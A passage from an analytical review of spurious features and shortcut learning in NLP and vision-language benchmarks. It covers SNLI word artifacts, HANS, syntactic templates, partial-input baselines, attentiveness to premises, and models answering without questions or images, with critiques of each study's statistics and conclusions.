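Rejecting a third of the negative examples is enough to produce the 60% share. Collecting more examples from the same workers doesn't help, because the share stays at 60% and $z$ grows with $n$.

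A high $z$ is therefore evidence that a lean is real, but not that it is large. In SNLI, "for" and "to" had two of the highest scores, both for the neutral label, presumably because workers added purposes like "to catch a stick". Yet someone who guessed the label from "to" would do only slightly better than chance. Gardner and colleagues found that a model trained on SNLI had still learned such associations. Given a single word as input, it assigned a label 7.9 to 14.7 points more probability, depending on the label, for the 50 words with the highest $z$ than for the 50 with the lowest. They note that one-word inputs are very unnatural.

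One remedy is to edit examples by hand and relabel them. One analysis implies that the edits should change the label about half the time. In one set of edited yes/no questions, the edits changed the label 43% of the time for a typical word, and almost no words in the edited set detectably favored one answer. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and words in the edited reviews favored one label as strongly as in the originals. This is because reversing every label turns a word's association with "positive" into an association with "negative", which is just as useful to a model.

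### Words that ought to matter

Gardner and colleagues say that all simple correlations between words and labels are spurious. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, reply that the term covers very different cases. In "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", the director's name is irrelevant, since any other name would leave the review just as favourable. But a reader needs the word "not" to tell that the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time".

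They separate the two cases by how necessary and how sufficient the word is for the correct label, rather than for a model's answer. Necessity is the chance that replacing the word would change the label, and sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to an example with a different label would change that label to the one the word predicts. "Spielberg" is low on both. "Not" is high on necessity but low on sufficiency, because plenty of sentences with "not" don't contradict anything. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) also objects to treating all word–label correlations alike, and considers whether the word has a direct causal link to the label.

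The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because Gardner and colleagues' condition only requires that no word predict the label by itself. A dataset can meet it even if a word is essential to every example that contains it. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of reviews that say "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad". Half of the reviews with "not" are positive and half are negative, so "not" has a $z$ of zero, yet deleting it always reverses the correct label.

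Joshi and colleagues are right, though, that a high $z$ doesn't show that people would ignore a word. Someone who saw only the word "amazing" in a review would guess that the review was favourable, and would usually be right. So the test can find words that predict a label, but deciding which of them a person would not use requires a judgment about meaning or an experiment on readers.

The two kinds of word also need different experiments. Researchers can test whether a model relies on a director's name by changing the name, because the answer should stay the same. Changing "not" should change the answer, so they have to keep it and change the words around it. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) added phrases such as "and green is not red" to the ends of MultiNLI hypotheses, which leaves the correct label unchanged. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to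 54.3%. Some of that drop was probably caused by the irrelevant text rather than the negation, because phrases without a negation, such as "and red is red" repeated five times, lowered accuracy to 67.4%. It is also unclear from accuracy alone whether the new mistakes were "contradiction" answers, as expected if GPT-4 used "not" as a shortcut.

*Caliper* (2026) replaced the content nouns in two sets of questions about causes and effects, and the scores of nine frontier models fell by an average of 29.6 points on one set and 18.0 on the other. The models clearly relied on the nouns. But people may need many of those nouns too, because whether a thrown object breaks a window, for example, depends on what the object is.

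### Rules about word overlap

Artifacts can involve the relation between two sentences as well as single words. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of hypotheses that are not entailed. A model could learn from this to answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test called HANS to detect this rule and two narrower versions of it.

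| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis the rule wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap: accept any rearrangement of the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence: accept any unbroken run of words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent: accept any complete phrase or clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

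Training on MultiNLI does little to penalize these rules. The overlap rule applies to 2,419 training pairs and gives the right answer for 2,158 (89%). About half of the exceptions have a negation only in the premise, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could handle them with a second crude rule. More recent datasets can have the same weakness. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), guessing the label from the amount of overlap scored 57% before filtering and 54% afterwards, but only 40% on a harder subset.

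HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 patterns. The first sentence entails the second in only half of the pairs, but the rules would label them all "entailment". McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI, and the best, BERT, scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test. On HANS, it got at least 95% of the entailment pairs right under each rule, but only 16%, 4% and 16% of the non-entailment pairs. When the subject and object changed places, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", its accuracy was 0%.

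People also found HANS hard. Online workers averaged 76%, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded everyone who failed a simple check, though three linguists averaged 97%. The workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so they don't seem to have been following the overlap rules.

Joshi and colleagues give a reason to doubt that word overlap explains all of BERT's failure. They tested models on ordinary MultiNLI pairs in which the premise contains over 80% of the hypothesis's words but does not entail the hypothesis. A BERT model got 82.5% of these right, compared with 12.9% of the comparable HANS pairs. RoBERTa, a larger model, got 93.6% and 56.2% right. HANS uses passives and other constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, and the models may rely on overlap mainly when they can't handle the grammar.

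Retraining supports the same conclusion. After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs in the style of HANS to the training data, BERT scored almost 100% on HANS, so it could learn the distinctions. But in one trial they left out the pairs in which a passive premise entails the hypothesis and kept those in which it doesn't. BERT then got every pair of the omitted kind wrong. It had apparently replaced one shortcut with another, that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis.

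The later scores below are for pairs that are not entailed. The first row comes from *UNMASK* (2026), which retrained BERT in the ordinary way. The other rows come from Yuan and colleagues, who prompted the models without worked examples.

| Model | Overlap (%) | Subsequence (%) | Constituent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained again | 9.5 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 42.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 |
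| GPT-4 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 |

So BERT's result holds up, but by 2024 the best large language models mostly avoided the overlap rule, though they were more prone to its narrower versions. Gemini Pro, for instance, concluded from "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" that the professor had recommended them. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS as a whole, higher than McCoy and colleagues' online workers but lower than their linguists. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the progress, at least in Llama-style models, because *Lost in Inference* found almost no HANS sentences in the training text of two such models.

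A model trained on one small dataset can still rely on words that predict the label without justifying it. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models on a small part of MultiNLI and found that their performance on HANS could improve, mainly on pairs where the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

### When grammar gives the answer away

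Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, looked for artifacts in the grammar of a prompt instead of its words. A syntactic template is a common sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?", for example, is an adverb, a verb, a name and a participle. They call a template $\tau$ spuriously predictive in a subject area $d$ if it is much more frequent there than in the data as a whole:

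$$P(\tau \mid d) \gg P(\tau)$$

If a tenth of all questions are about geography, and a grammatical template occurs in 40% of those but only 5% of questions overall, then $0.1 \times 0.4 / 0.05$, or 80%, of the questions with that template are about geography. A model can therefore guess the subject without using any content words. In one illustration, a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the grammar of a real question but no meaning.

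For a controlled test, they took facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in, and gave each type of fact its own template. They kept the wording vague so only the template would indicate the type. They then trained three sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, on 21,606 such sentences and had them complete new versions. These are the versions for countries, with Paris filled in.

| Change | Wording | What it preserves |
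|---|---|---|
| Exact | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with … | everything |
| Synonym | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to … | template and meaning |
| Antonym | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with … | template |
| Disfluent | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under … | template |
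| Paraphrase | … a fundamental association exists between Paris and … | meaning |

They also tested each fact with templates for other types of fact. In each cell of the results, the first number is the percentage of correct completions with the fact's usual template (or, for paraphrases, a rewording of it), and the second is the percentage with a template for another type of fact.

| Change | 1B parameters | 7B parameters | 13B parameters |
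|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93 / 42 | 92 / 51 | 94 / 40 |
| Synonym | 91 / 40 | 91 / 43 | 93 / 42 |
| Antonym | 90 / 41 | 90 / 49 | 93 / 56 |
| Disfluent | 24 / 25 | 22 / 27 | 13 / 24 |
| Paraphrase | 53 / 44 | 75 / 63 | 84 / 50 |

The smallest model scored 90% when antonyms replaced words in the same template, but only 53% when a paraphrase kept the meaning and changed the template. The gap was much smaller in the largest model. A familiar template was not enough by itself, since nonsense mostly did not produce the usual answer, despite the Paris example.

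The antonym result is weaker than it looks. To "lack a detachment" from France means, if anything, to be attached to it, so "France" is a reasonable way to finish that sentence. The borrowed templates have a similar problem. The training sentences never said "is located in", and only the template indicated which fact was wanted. Given the template for saying what kind of thing something is, one model completed a sentence about Catalonia with "province". Shaib and colleagues counted this as wrong because they wanted "Spain", but the answer follows the rule they had taught the model. The experiment shows convincingly that models can learn to infer a sentence's topic from its grammar, but it is less clear that a person with the same training would have answered differently.

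They then tested existing models on tasks from FlanV2, a collection of training prompts with fixed templates. One task was to judge whether a tweet was positive, negative or neutral. Since they couldn't see which templates each model had learned for a task, they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with its exact wording, and unfamiliar otherwise. Each cell in the table gives accuracy with familiar templates, then with unfamiliar ones.

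| Model | Synonym (%) | Antonym (%) | Disfluent (%) | Paraphrase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7B | 85 / 48 | 46 / 33 | 15 / 14 | 59 / 24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33 / 33 | 67 / 22 | 83 / 56 | 50 / 67 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 / 44 | 50 / 44 | 25 / 44 | 88 / 67 |
| GPT-4o | 69 / 36 | 50 / 14 | 50 / 50 | 75 / 57 |

This way of sorting the templates nearly guarantees a gap. If a model fails with one wording, it will probably also fail with a close synonym, whatever the reason. The samples also look very small. All of GPT-4o mini's scores with familiar templates are multiples of an eighth, and its other scores are multiples of a ninth, so each group may have had only eight or nine prompts. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they don't know whether those models were trained on FlanV2. They tested no reasoning models.

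Individual replies are more informative, because some of the reversed questions have a clear answer. In one example, GPT-4o mini had to choose which attitude a tweet did *not* express: positive, negative or neutral. The tweet was about doing some art and then satisfying a craving to play The Sims. The model answered "positive", the tweet's recorded label, as if the "not" were missing. It may have done so because the template was familiar, or because people usually ask which attitude a text does express.

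## Answering without the question or the premise

A simple classifier labelled 67% of SNLI's test pairs correctly from the hypotheses alone, thanks to giveaway words and similar clues. Partial-input models like this one, which receive only part of each example, show how much that part reveals about the correct answer. They don't show whether a model given both sentences ignores the premise, which takes a different kind of test. The same is true of any task with two inputs, such as a question and a passage.

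### How to build a partial-input model

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure in four steps. Researchers choose which part of the input to keep, cut every training and test example down to that part, train a model from scratch on the shortened training examples, and measure its accuracy on the shortened test examples. A model trained only on hypotheses is therefore tested on the kind of input it was trained on, unlike a model trained on premise-hypothesis pairs and then tested without the premise.

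Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a model without the premise on ten datasets. They took a network that turns the premise and the hypothesis into vectors and compares them, and kept only the part that handles the hypothesis. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six datasets, and no better on the other four. The table shows some of the results.

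| Dataset | Commonest label (%) | Hypothesis only (%) | Best result with both sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 69.0 | 89.3 |
| SPR | 65.4 | 86.6 | 80.6 |
| SciTail | 60.0 | 66.6 | 77.3 |
| SICK | 56.9 | 56.9 | 84.6 |

On SPR, the hypothesis-only model did better than any published system that used both sentences. SPR's hypotheses include "The judge was aware of the dismissing", which a person could often guess is true because judges usually know about dismissals. Poliak and colleagues accept that a model may legitimately use such knowledge of the world, but object to it using statistical quirks in the dataset. An accuracy score doesn't show which of these the model used.

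In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) applied the method to questions about passages. They randomized the unwanted input instead of removing it, so that existing systems could run unchanged. For a passage-only model, they paired each passage and answer with a random question. For a question-only model, they replaced the passage with random words and scattered the possible answers among them.

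| Task | Both inputs | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| News stories, missing name (%) | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Children's books, missing verb (%) | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's books, missing preposition (%) | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |

In the children's book test, a system gets 20 sentences of a story and fills a gap in the next sentence from ten options. The system did slightly better on verbs and prepositions without the story. People would often manage without the story too, since the sentence around a missing preposition usually narrows down the options.

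Kaushik and Lipton conclude that SQuAD is unusually well designed. But the question-only score was bound to be low, because SQuAD answers are spans of the passage, and a system can match little in a passage replaced with gibberish. The passage-only score is more informative. It suggests that when input reduction left DrQA with one or two words of the question, DrQA did not usually get its answers from the passage alone, though Kaushik and Lipton tested a different system.

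### Tricks that need both sentences

A dataset can contain artifacts even if a partial-input model fails on it. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 by altering SNLI so that models could get the labels right without understanding anything. They replaced each premise with the name of the label and included every hypothesis three times, once with each label. A hypothesis-only model can't beat chance on this dataset, but a model with both inputs can score 100%.

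A model that sees only the premise would expose that trick immediately, so they designed a second one that puts one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. Only the combination of the two words gives the label.

| Word in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
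| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. If the nine combinations are equally common, then for any single code word $w$ and any label $y$,

$$p(y \mid w) = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

so neither word is any use alone. When the dataset consists of just these nine combinations, both kinds of partial-input model are stuck at chance. Gardner and colleagues' test for words that lean toward a label would find nothing either, because it also examines one word at a time.

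SNLI seems to contain weaker patterns of this kind. In the 2019 study, a BERT model trained on hypotheses alone scored 70.10%, and another trained on each hypothesis plus the last noun of its premise scored 74.6%. The gain of 4.5 points is about 15% of the first model's error rate. With full premises, BERT scored 88.28%.

In one example, the premise describes a boy smiling at the camera, and the hypothesis is that he is crying. The hypothesis-only model wrongly answered "entailment", but the model that was also given the word "camera" correctly answered "contradiction". Many children in SNLI's captions smile at cameras, and several of them appeared in the most similar training examples.

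Feng and colleagues seem to go too far in regarding the extra noun as useless to people and therefore as an artifact. Someone who had to guess from "camera" might well think of a smiling child. In another of their examples, the noun "train" is a real but incomplete reason to say yes to the hypothesis that a boy is playing with toys. The experiment does show that hypothesis-only accuracy underestimates how accurate a model can be without reading the premise properly.

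### Editing the premise

A successful partial-input model is no better as evidence about ordinary models. Write each example as a context $c$, such as the premise, and a target $t$, such as the hypothesis. A partial-input model $g$ succeeds if $g(t)$ is usually the correct label. An ordinary model $f$ ignores the context if

$$f(c', t) = f(c, t)$$

whatever context $c'$ replaces the original. The first fact does not imply the second. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare the situation to teaching a person from examples that contain a way to cheat. If the teacher withholds the context, the student has to cheat. With the context, the student may learn to do the task properly.

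They tested this by hand-editing 600 examples from two datasets. Half came from SNLI, with 50 pairs for each change of label. In one pair, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field. They rewrote the premise to put the girl on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, so that it entailed the same hypothesis. A RoBERTa model trained on whole pairs then labelled the edited pairs.

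| Original label | New label | Accuracy on edited pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90 |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78 |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78 |
| Entailment | Neutral | 76 |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76 |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42 |

In the other 300 examples, the task was to decide whether a new fact makes a hypothesis more or less likely. If a concert is taking place in a dark hall, for example, the fact "Blackout curtains cover the windows" makes it less likely that the concert is at night and more likely that it is during the day. A second RoBERTa model got 75% or 76% of these examples right after the edits, depending on the direction of the change.

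The test was deliberately hard for any model that relied on the target alone. Srikanth and Rudinger chose only examples that a partial-input model or a bag-of-words model had originally labelled correctly. A bag-of-words model counts words and short phrases with little regard for how they fit together. After the edits, bag-of-words models scored 16% on the SNLI examples and 24.3% on the others, well below the 33% and 50% expected from guessing, presumably because they mostly kept their old answers.

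RoBERTa clearly used the premise, but "they don't" in the paper's title overstates the result. The SNLI model gave the new label 73% of the time, averaged over the six rows. The 42% is hard to dismiss even with only 50 pairs. Neutral hypotheses tend to contain added details and reasons, and the model may have kept treating these as signs of "neutral" even after the premise confirmed them.

Some of the other errors may be due to doubtful labels. One author wrote the edits and the other labelled them without knowing the intended answer. Their chance-adjusted agreement on the SNLI examples was 0.78, which means they gave the same label about 85% of the time if the three labels are equally common. Scores of 76% and 78% look respectable compared with that 85%.

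### Swapping in random premises

Writing edits by hand is slow. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, instead replaced each premise with one from a randomly chosen example. Two unrelated sentences should be neutral, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. They called the share of such answers that changed the model's attentiveness:

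$$\text{attentiveness} = P\big(f(c', t) \neq f(c, t) \,\big|\, f(c, t) \neq \text{neutral}\big)$$

This measures the ordinary model itself, without giving it an unfamiliar kind of input, such as a hypothesis with no premise.

The results depended heavily on the dataset. On RTE, a small inference dataset whose hypotheses contain relatively few clues to the answer, 10 fine-tuned models changed 97% to 100% of these answers. On MultiNLI, 12 models changed 46.9% to 81.8%. One MultiNLI example pairs a hypothesis about a senior executive's plan with a premise about who settled the Ligurian coast. If a model still answers "contradiction" to a pair like that, it must be relying largely on the hypothesis.

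Elazar and colleagues present this result as more mixed than Srikanth and Rudinger's, but the numbers are close. Their two RoBERTa models changed 69.8% and 73.4% of their answers on MultiNLI, and Srikanth and Rudinger's RoBERTa gave the right new label for 73% of the edited SNLI pairs. The measures differ, but both suggest that RoBERTa usually responded to the premise, though the hypothesis still often determined the answer.

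They also argue that a model can be attentive to both inputs even when one alone reveals a lot about the answer. Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 changed about 98% of their answers when the passage no longer matched the question, yet a question-only model reportedly scored 98.5%. I would not rely much on the 98.5% figure.

That score is higher than systems with both inputs usually achieve, so it may reflect how the researchers set up or scored the test.

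BLIP, a system that answers questions about pictures, changed 65.1% of its answers when the picture was swapped and 89.6% when the question was swapped. This suggests that it pays more attention to the question, although the paper describes the result as greater attention to pictures. Some of the unchanged answers were still correct. In a hand check of 25 swapped pictures, four questions had the same correct answer as before, usually "no".

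OpenAI's early large language model GPT-3 was attentive to MultiNLI premises 92.9% of the time with no worked examples in the prompt. This fell to 66.0% with one example of each label and 62.0% with three, although accuracy on the ordinary test improved. Elazar and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 had memorised parts of the test, but memorisation alone would not explain why it was so attentive without examples. The examples may have led it to use the links between hypotheses and labels, but the study doesn't test this.

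Adding randomly mismatched pairs labeled "neutral" to the training data raised one model's attentiveness from 71.5% to 99.7% without changing its ordinary accuracy of 89.3%. The model may have learned only to detect when two sentences have nothing in common. As Elazar and colleagues point out, a model that only checks for shared words would do nearly perfectly on their test and still fail HANS. The test doesn't work on SNLI, because SNLI's captions describe such similar scenes that only 70% of 50 random pairs were really neutral.

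### Multiple choice without the question

Large language models can attempt a task with part of the input missing, without being retrained. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models the answer options from three multiple-choice tests but withheld the questions. The prompts included between 5 and 25 solved examples in the same format. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model clearly outscored a baseline that always chose the most common answer letter. The highest score was 58.5%, by Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a described scene. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a program wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed many of the answers.

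They also tested for memorisation by restoring the question but making the options useless, for instance by printing the correct answer next to all four letters. Only a model that had memorised the correct letter could then do well, and none did much better than the baseline. This rules out simple recall of the letter, but training on the questions could still have affected the results in other ways.

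Next, the models judged each option separately as true or false. A model that marked $k$ options as true scored $1/k$ if the correct one was among them and zero otherwise. A model that marked none as true scored 0.25. On the school science test ARC and the college-level test MMLU, models did worse this way than when they had all four options together. So with all four, they were partly comparing the options with one another, as a student might pick the only even number from a list.

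In a third experiment, the models guessed the missing question and then answered their own guess. On ARC and MMLU, this worked about as well as choosing an option directly. The researchers examined 43 ARC cases in which Llama 2 had picked the correct option and written a question that one of the options could answer. In 42% of these cases, its question meant the same as the original.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) repeated the test with 12 newer models, this time without solved examples. It used 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA, and ran each model with and without written reasoning before the answer. Every model scored well above chance without the questions. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where guessing would give about 25%.

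Reasoning helped more when the models had the questions. Without the questions, it significantly improved accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and test. With them, it did so in 27 combinations according to the paper's introduction, but 25 according to its results section. On SuperGPQA, a few models scored about the same with and without the question when they answered immediately, so their ordinary scores there may depend heavily on the answer options. Reasoning widened the gap between scores with and without the question.

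To find out how the models chose answers, the researchers read 180 ARC reasoning traces (the text a model writes before its answer). They sorted what they found into several strategies.

| Strategy | Example from the traces |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts | A statement that living things need energy is always true |
| Eliminating false options | Rabbits don't eat mice |
| Finding patterns | Three of the options are non-renewable resources |
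| Inferring the question | The question is probably about how to get reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

Most of these strategies draw on knowledge that the test is meant to measure, and students with partial knowledge guess in similar ways. When a model chose the correct option on ARC, its guess at the missing question matched the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly. The figures for MMLU were 77% and 13%.

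The match between the inferred and original questions doesn't prove that inferring the question led to the answer. A model that already favoured the right option for another reason could write a question to fit it, and that question would tend to resemble the original. Balepur and colleagues also can't rule out that the questions were in the models' training data, although no inferred question matched the original word for word.

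They write that both shallow cues and inconsistent reasoning predict failure on ARC. But in their analysis, only shallow cues are statistically significant at the usual threshold ($p = 0.002$, against $0.067$ for inconsistency), and on MMLU neither is. Neither study gave people the options alone, so it is unclear how unusual a score of 55.7% is.

### Reasoning traces as evidence

All these strategies were identified from the models' written reasoning, which may not be what determined their answers. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks on this in 2025. Models usually gave the same answer with and without reasoning. Over 90% of the time, GPT-5 could tell from a reasoning trace which option the model had chosen. When the researchers tampered with the options in 42 questions, for example by replacing one with "banana", the models always changed their answer or mentioned the oddity.

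A trace that only rationalised a choice would easily pass the first two checks. The third check is stronger, but its banana is hard to overlook among scientific statements. The DeepSeek model that Im and colleagues studied often did not mention a subtler influence, the suggestion that the narrator was at fault.

People are also poor at judging which parts of a trace mattered. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, took traces for school arithmetic problems and deleted one earlier sentence at a time to see whether the model would still write the same next sentence. They then gave 80 people 50 questions, each asking which of four earlier sentences had changed the next sentence when removed. The average score was 29%, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody exceeded 48%. The most popular answer to each question was right 40% of the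 time (the abstract gives 42%). People scored 37.8% on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% on those from Qwen3.

In one problem, a man runs 60-metre sprints, and the target sentence states that each sprint is 60 metres. Deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" affected the target sentence, but deleting the earlier sentence that gives the same distance did not, although it would be natural to expect the target sentence to depend on it.

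This example also shows that the result is less damning than it sounds, because the model could still get the distance from the problem itself. Leave-one-out has the same weakness when a text contains both "superb" and "delightful", since neither word seems to matter while the other remains. People may have been right about what information the model needed and wrong only about the effect of removing one copy of it. The change was also only in what the model wrote next, not necessarily in its final answer. Still, anyone who reads a trace and concludes that a model chose an option because it had inferred the question is making the kind of judgment that people got wrong in this test.

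Changing the options gives better evidence. One ARC question asks what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the engine, reasoning in its trace that it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. Balepur and colleagues then replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer. The model switched to the glass bottle, calling it the odd one out. In this case the trace matched the model's strategy, but Balepur and colleagues report the test for only one question.

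### Questions about pictures, without the picture

Kazemi and Elqursh's network answered some questions correctly from the picture alone. More recent studies have removed the picture and kept the question. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models from 2025 on six sets of questions about images or videos. It reports that the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average without the images. The models often described the missing pictures in detail. On a separate set of 200 questions with no pictures, the models tested did this without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time.

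The percentage of accuracy kept overstates how well a model can answer without images, because it includes lucky guesses. On yes/no questions, a model that scores 80% with images and guesses at random without them keeps 62.5% of its accuracy. The table gives plain accuracy for two of the models, based on the paper's counts of questions answered correctly without images.

| Test | Guessing (%) | GPT-5.1, with / without images (%) | Gemini 3 Pro, with / without images (%) |
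|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 25 | 76.0 / 47.9 | 81.0 / 44.6 |
| MedXpertQA (medicine) | 20 | 65.5 / 43.9 | 77.8 / 37.9 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20 | 61.5 / 43.8 | 68.8 / 32.1 |

Both models scored well above chance without images, and much higher with them. By these counts, Gemini 3 Pro kept only 47% to 55% of its accuracy without images. On the two biomedical tests, it gained more from the images than it had scored without them, although Asadi and colleagues state that this never happened for any model. They also say explicitly that they are not claiming models never use images.

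They propose cleaning each test by removing every question that any of the models under comparison answered correctly without the image. This cut MicroVQA by 77%. But if three models guess independently at random among five options, at least one will be right on about 49% of the questions, since $1 - 0.8^3 = 0.49$, so the filter also removes many questions whose text gives no clue to the answer. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining questions, below chance. The filter helps explain this low score, because it had removed every question that GPT-5.1 guessed correctly without the image.

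Asadi and colleagues also trained a partial-input model in the original sense by fine-tuning a small text-only model on hundreds of thousands of questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. It outscored every leading model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions evidently contain strong clues to the answers, but this doesn't show that the other models, which didn't have this training, were using the same clues.

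Models' accuracy without the images varies widely between tests. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) found that GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images. Six open models scored only 1% to 9% without images on the test in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026).

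Removing a picture can also change how a model behaves, apart from the information lost. LLaVA, a model for images and text, is built on the language model Vicuna. In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026), LLaVA scored 39.77% on questions that need no picture, while Vicuna scored 53.87% on the same text. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three tests in the table. They take this as a sign that the model works differently when it behaves as if an image were there, though the instruction may simply have made it more cautious.

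In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside two open models while the image was present. They compared cases where a model gave much the same reply with and without the image to cases where it declined to answer without it. Simple classifiers could tell the two kinds of case apart using the models' internal activity, with 57% to 75% accuracy in one set of tests where guessing would give 50%. The researchers hypothesize that some of the matching replies come from habits of wording and others from a picture the model invents internally. A model may also give the same reply twice because the image confirms what the text suggested.

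For questions about images, the closest counterpart to editing a premise is changing the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) selected 175 questions from a medical journal's quiz, all of which clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, while random guessing would score 20%. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%, so its earlier success had depended on which options appeared together. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without images because it usually declined to answer, as a careful person would.

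For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues then replaced the image with one that made a different option correct, without changing the text. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence of brittle shortcuts. But the models chose the option that matched the new image about half the time, which they could not have done so often if they had ignored it. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to read. The paper doesn't report how often the models wrongly chose the option that was correct for the original image, so we can't tell how many errors came from relying on the text and how many from misreading the new image.

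## Words that people highlight or look at, compared with models' words

To test whether a person relies on a word, researchers have to change or remove it and give people the altered text. People remember a version they have already read, so each version needs new readers. A 50-word review has 50 versions with one word missing, so testing it with three readers per version would take 150 people.

Researchers therefore tend to use evidence that is easier to collect. They ask people to highlight the words that support their answers, or they track people's eyes during reading. Both methods show which words stood out in some way, but neither tests whether people's answers would change without those words.

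### Reasons that people give

People usually highlight words after they have decided, so a human rationale is a report about a decision and can be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and when asked, almost all denied that position had affected their choice. Similarly, the first line of a review might convince a reader that the review is positive, but the reader might then highlight "superb" in the last line because it is easier to defend.

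Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) point out in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* that dataset makers typically give annotators the label and ask them to find words that support it. The highlights then show which words people think justify the label. They help in judging whether a model's evidence is legitimate, but they are weak evidence of how anyone would have reached the answer.

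Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues let people choose their own labels before highlighting. In the sentiment tasks, people marked all the words they thought were evidence for their label. For common-sense questions, they were asked to mark each word whose removal would lower their confidence. In effect, this asked people to estimate their own leave-one-out scores, though nobody removed the words to check the estimates.

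The 744 annotators belonged to six groups, defined by age and whether they identified as Black, Latino or white. The researchers looked only at texts that everyone had labelled the same way, and found that the groups differed systematically in the words they highlighted. Importance scores from 16 models generally matched the highlights of older and white annotators best. Larger models tended to match people's highlights less well, which the researchers had not expected.

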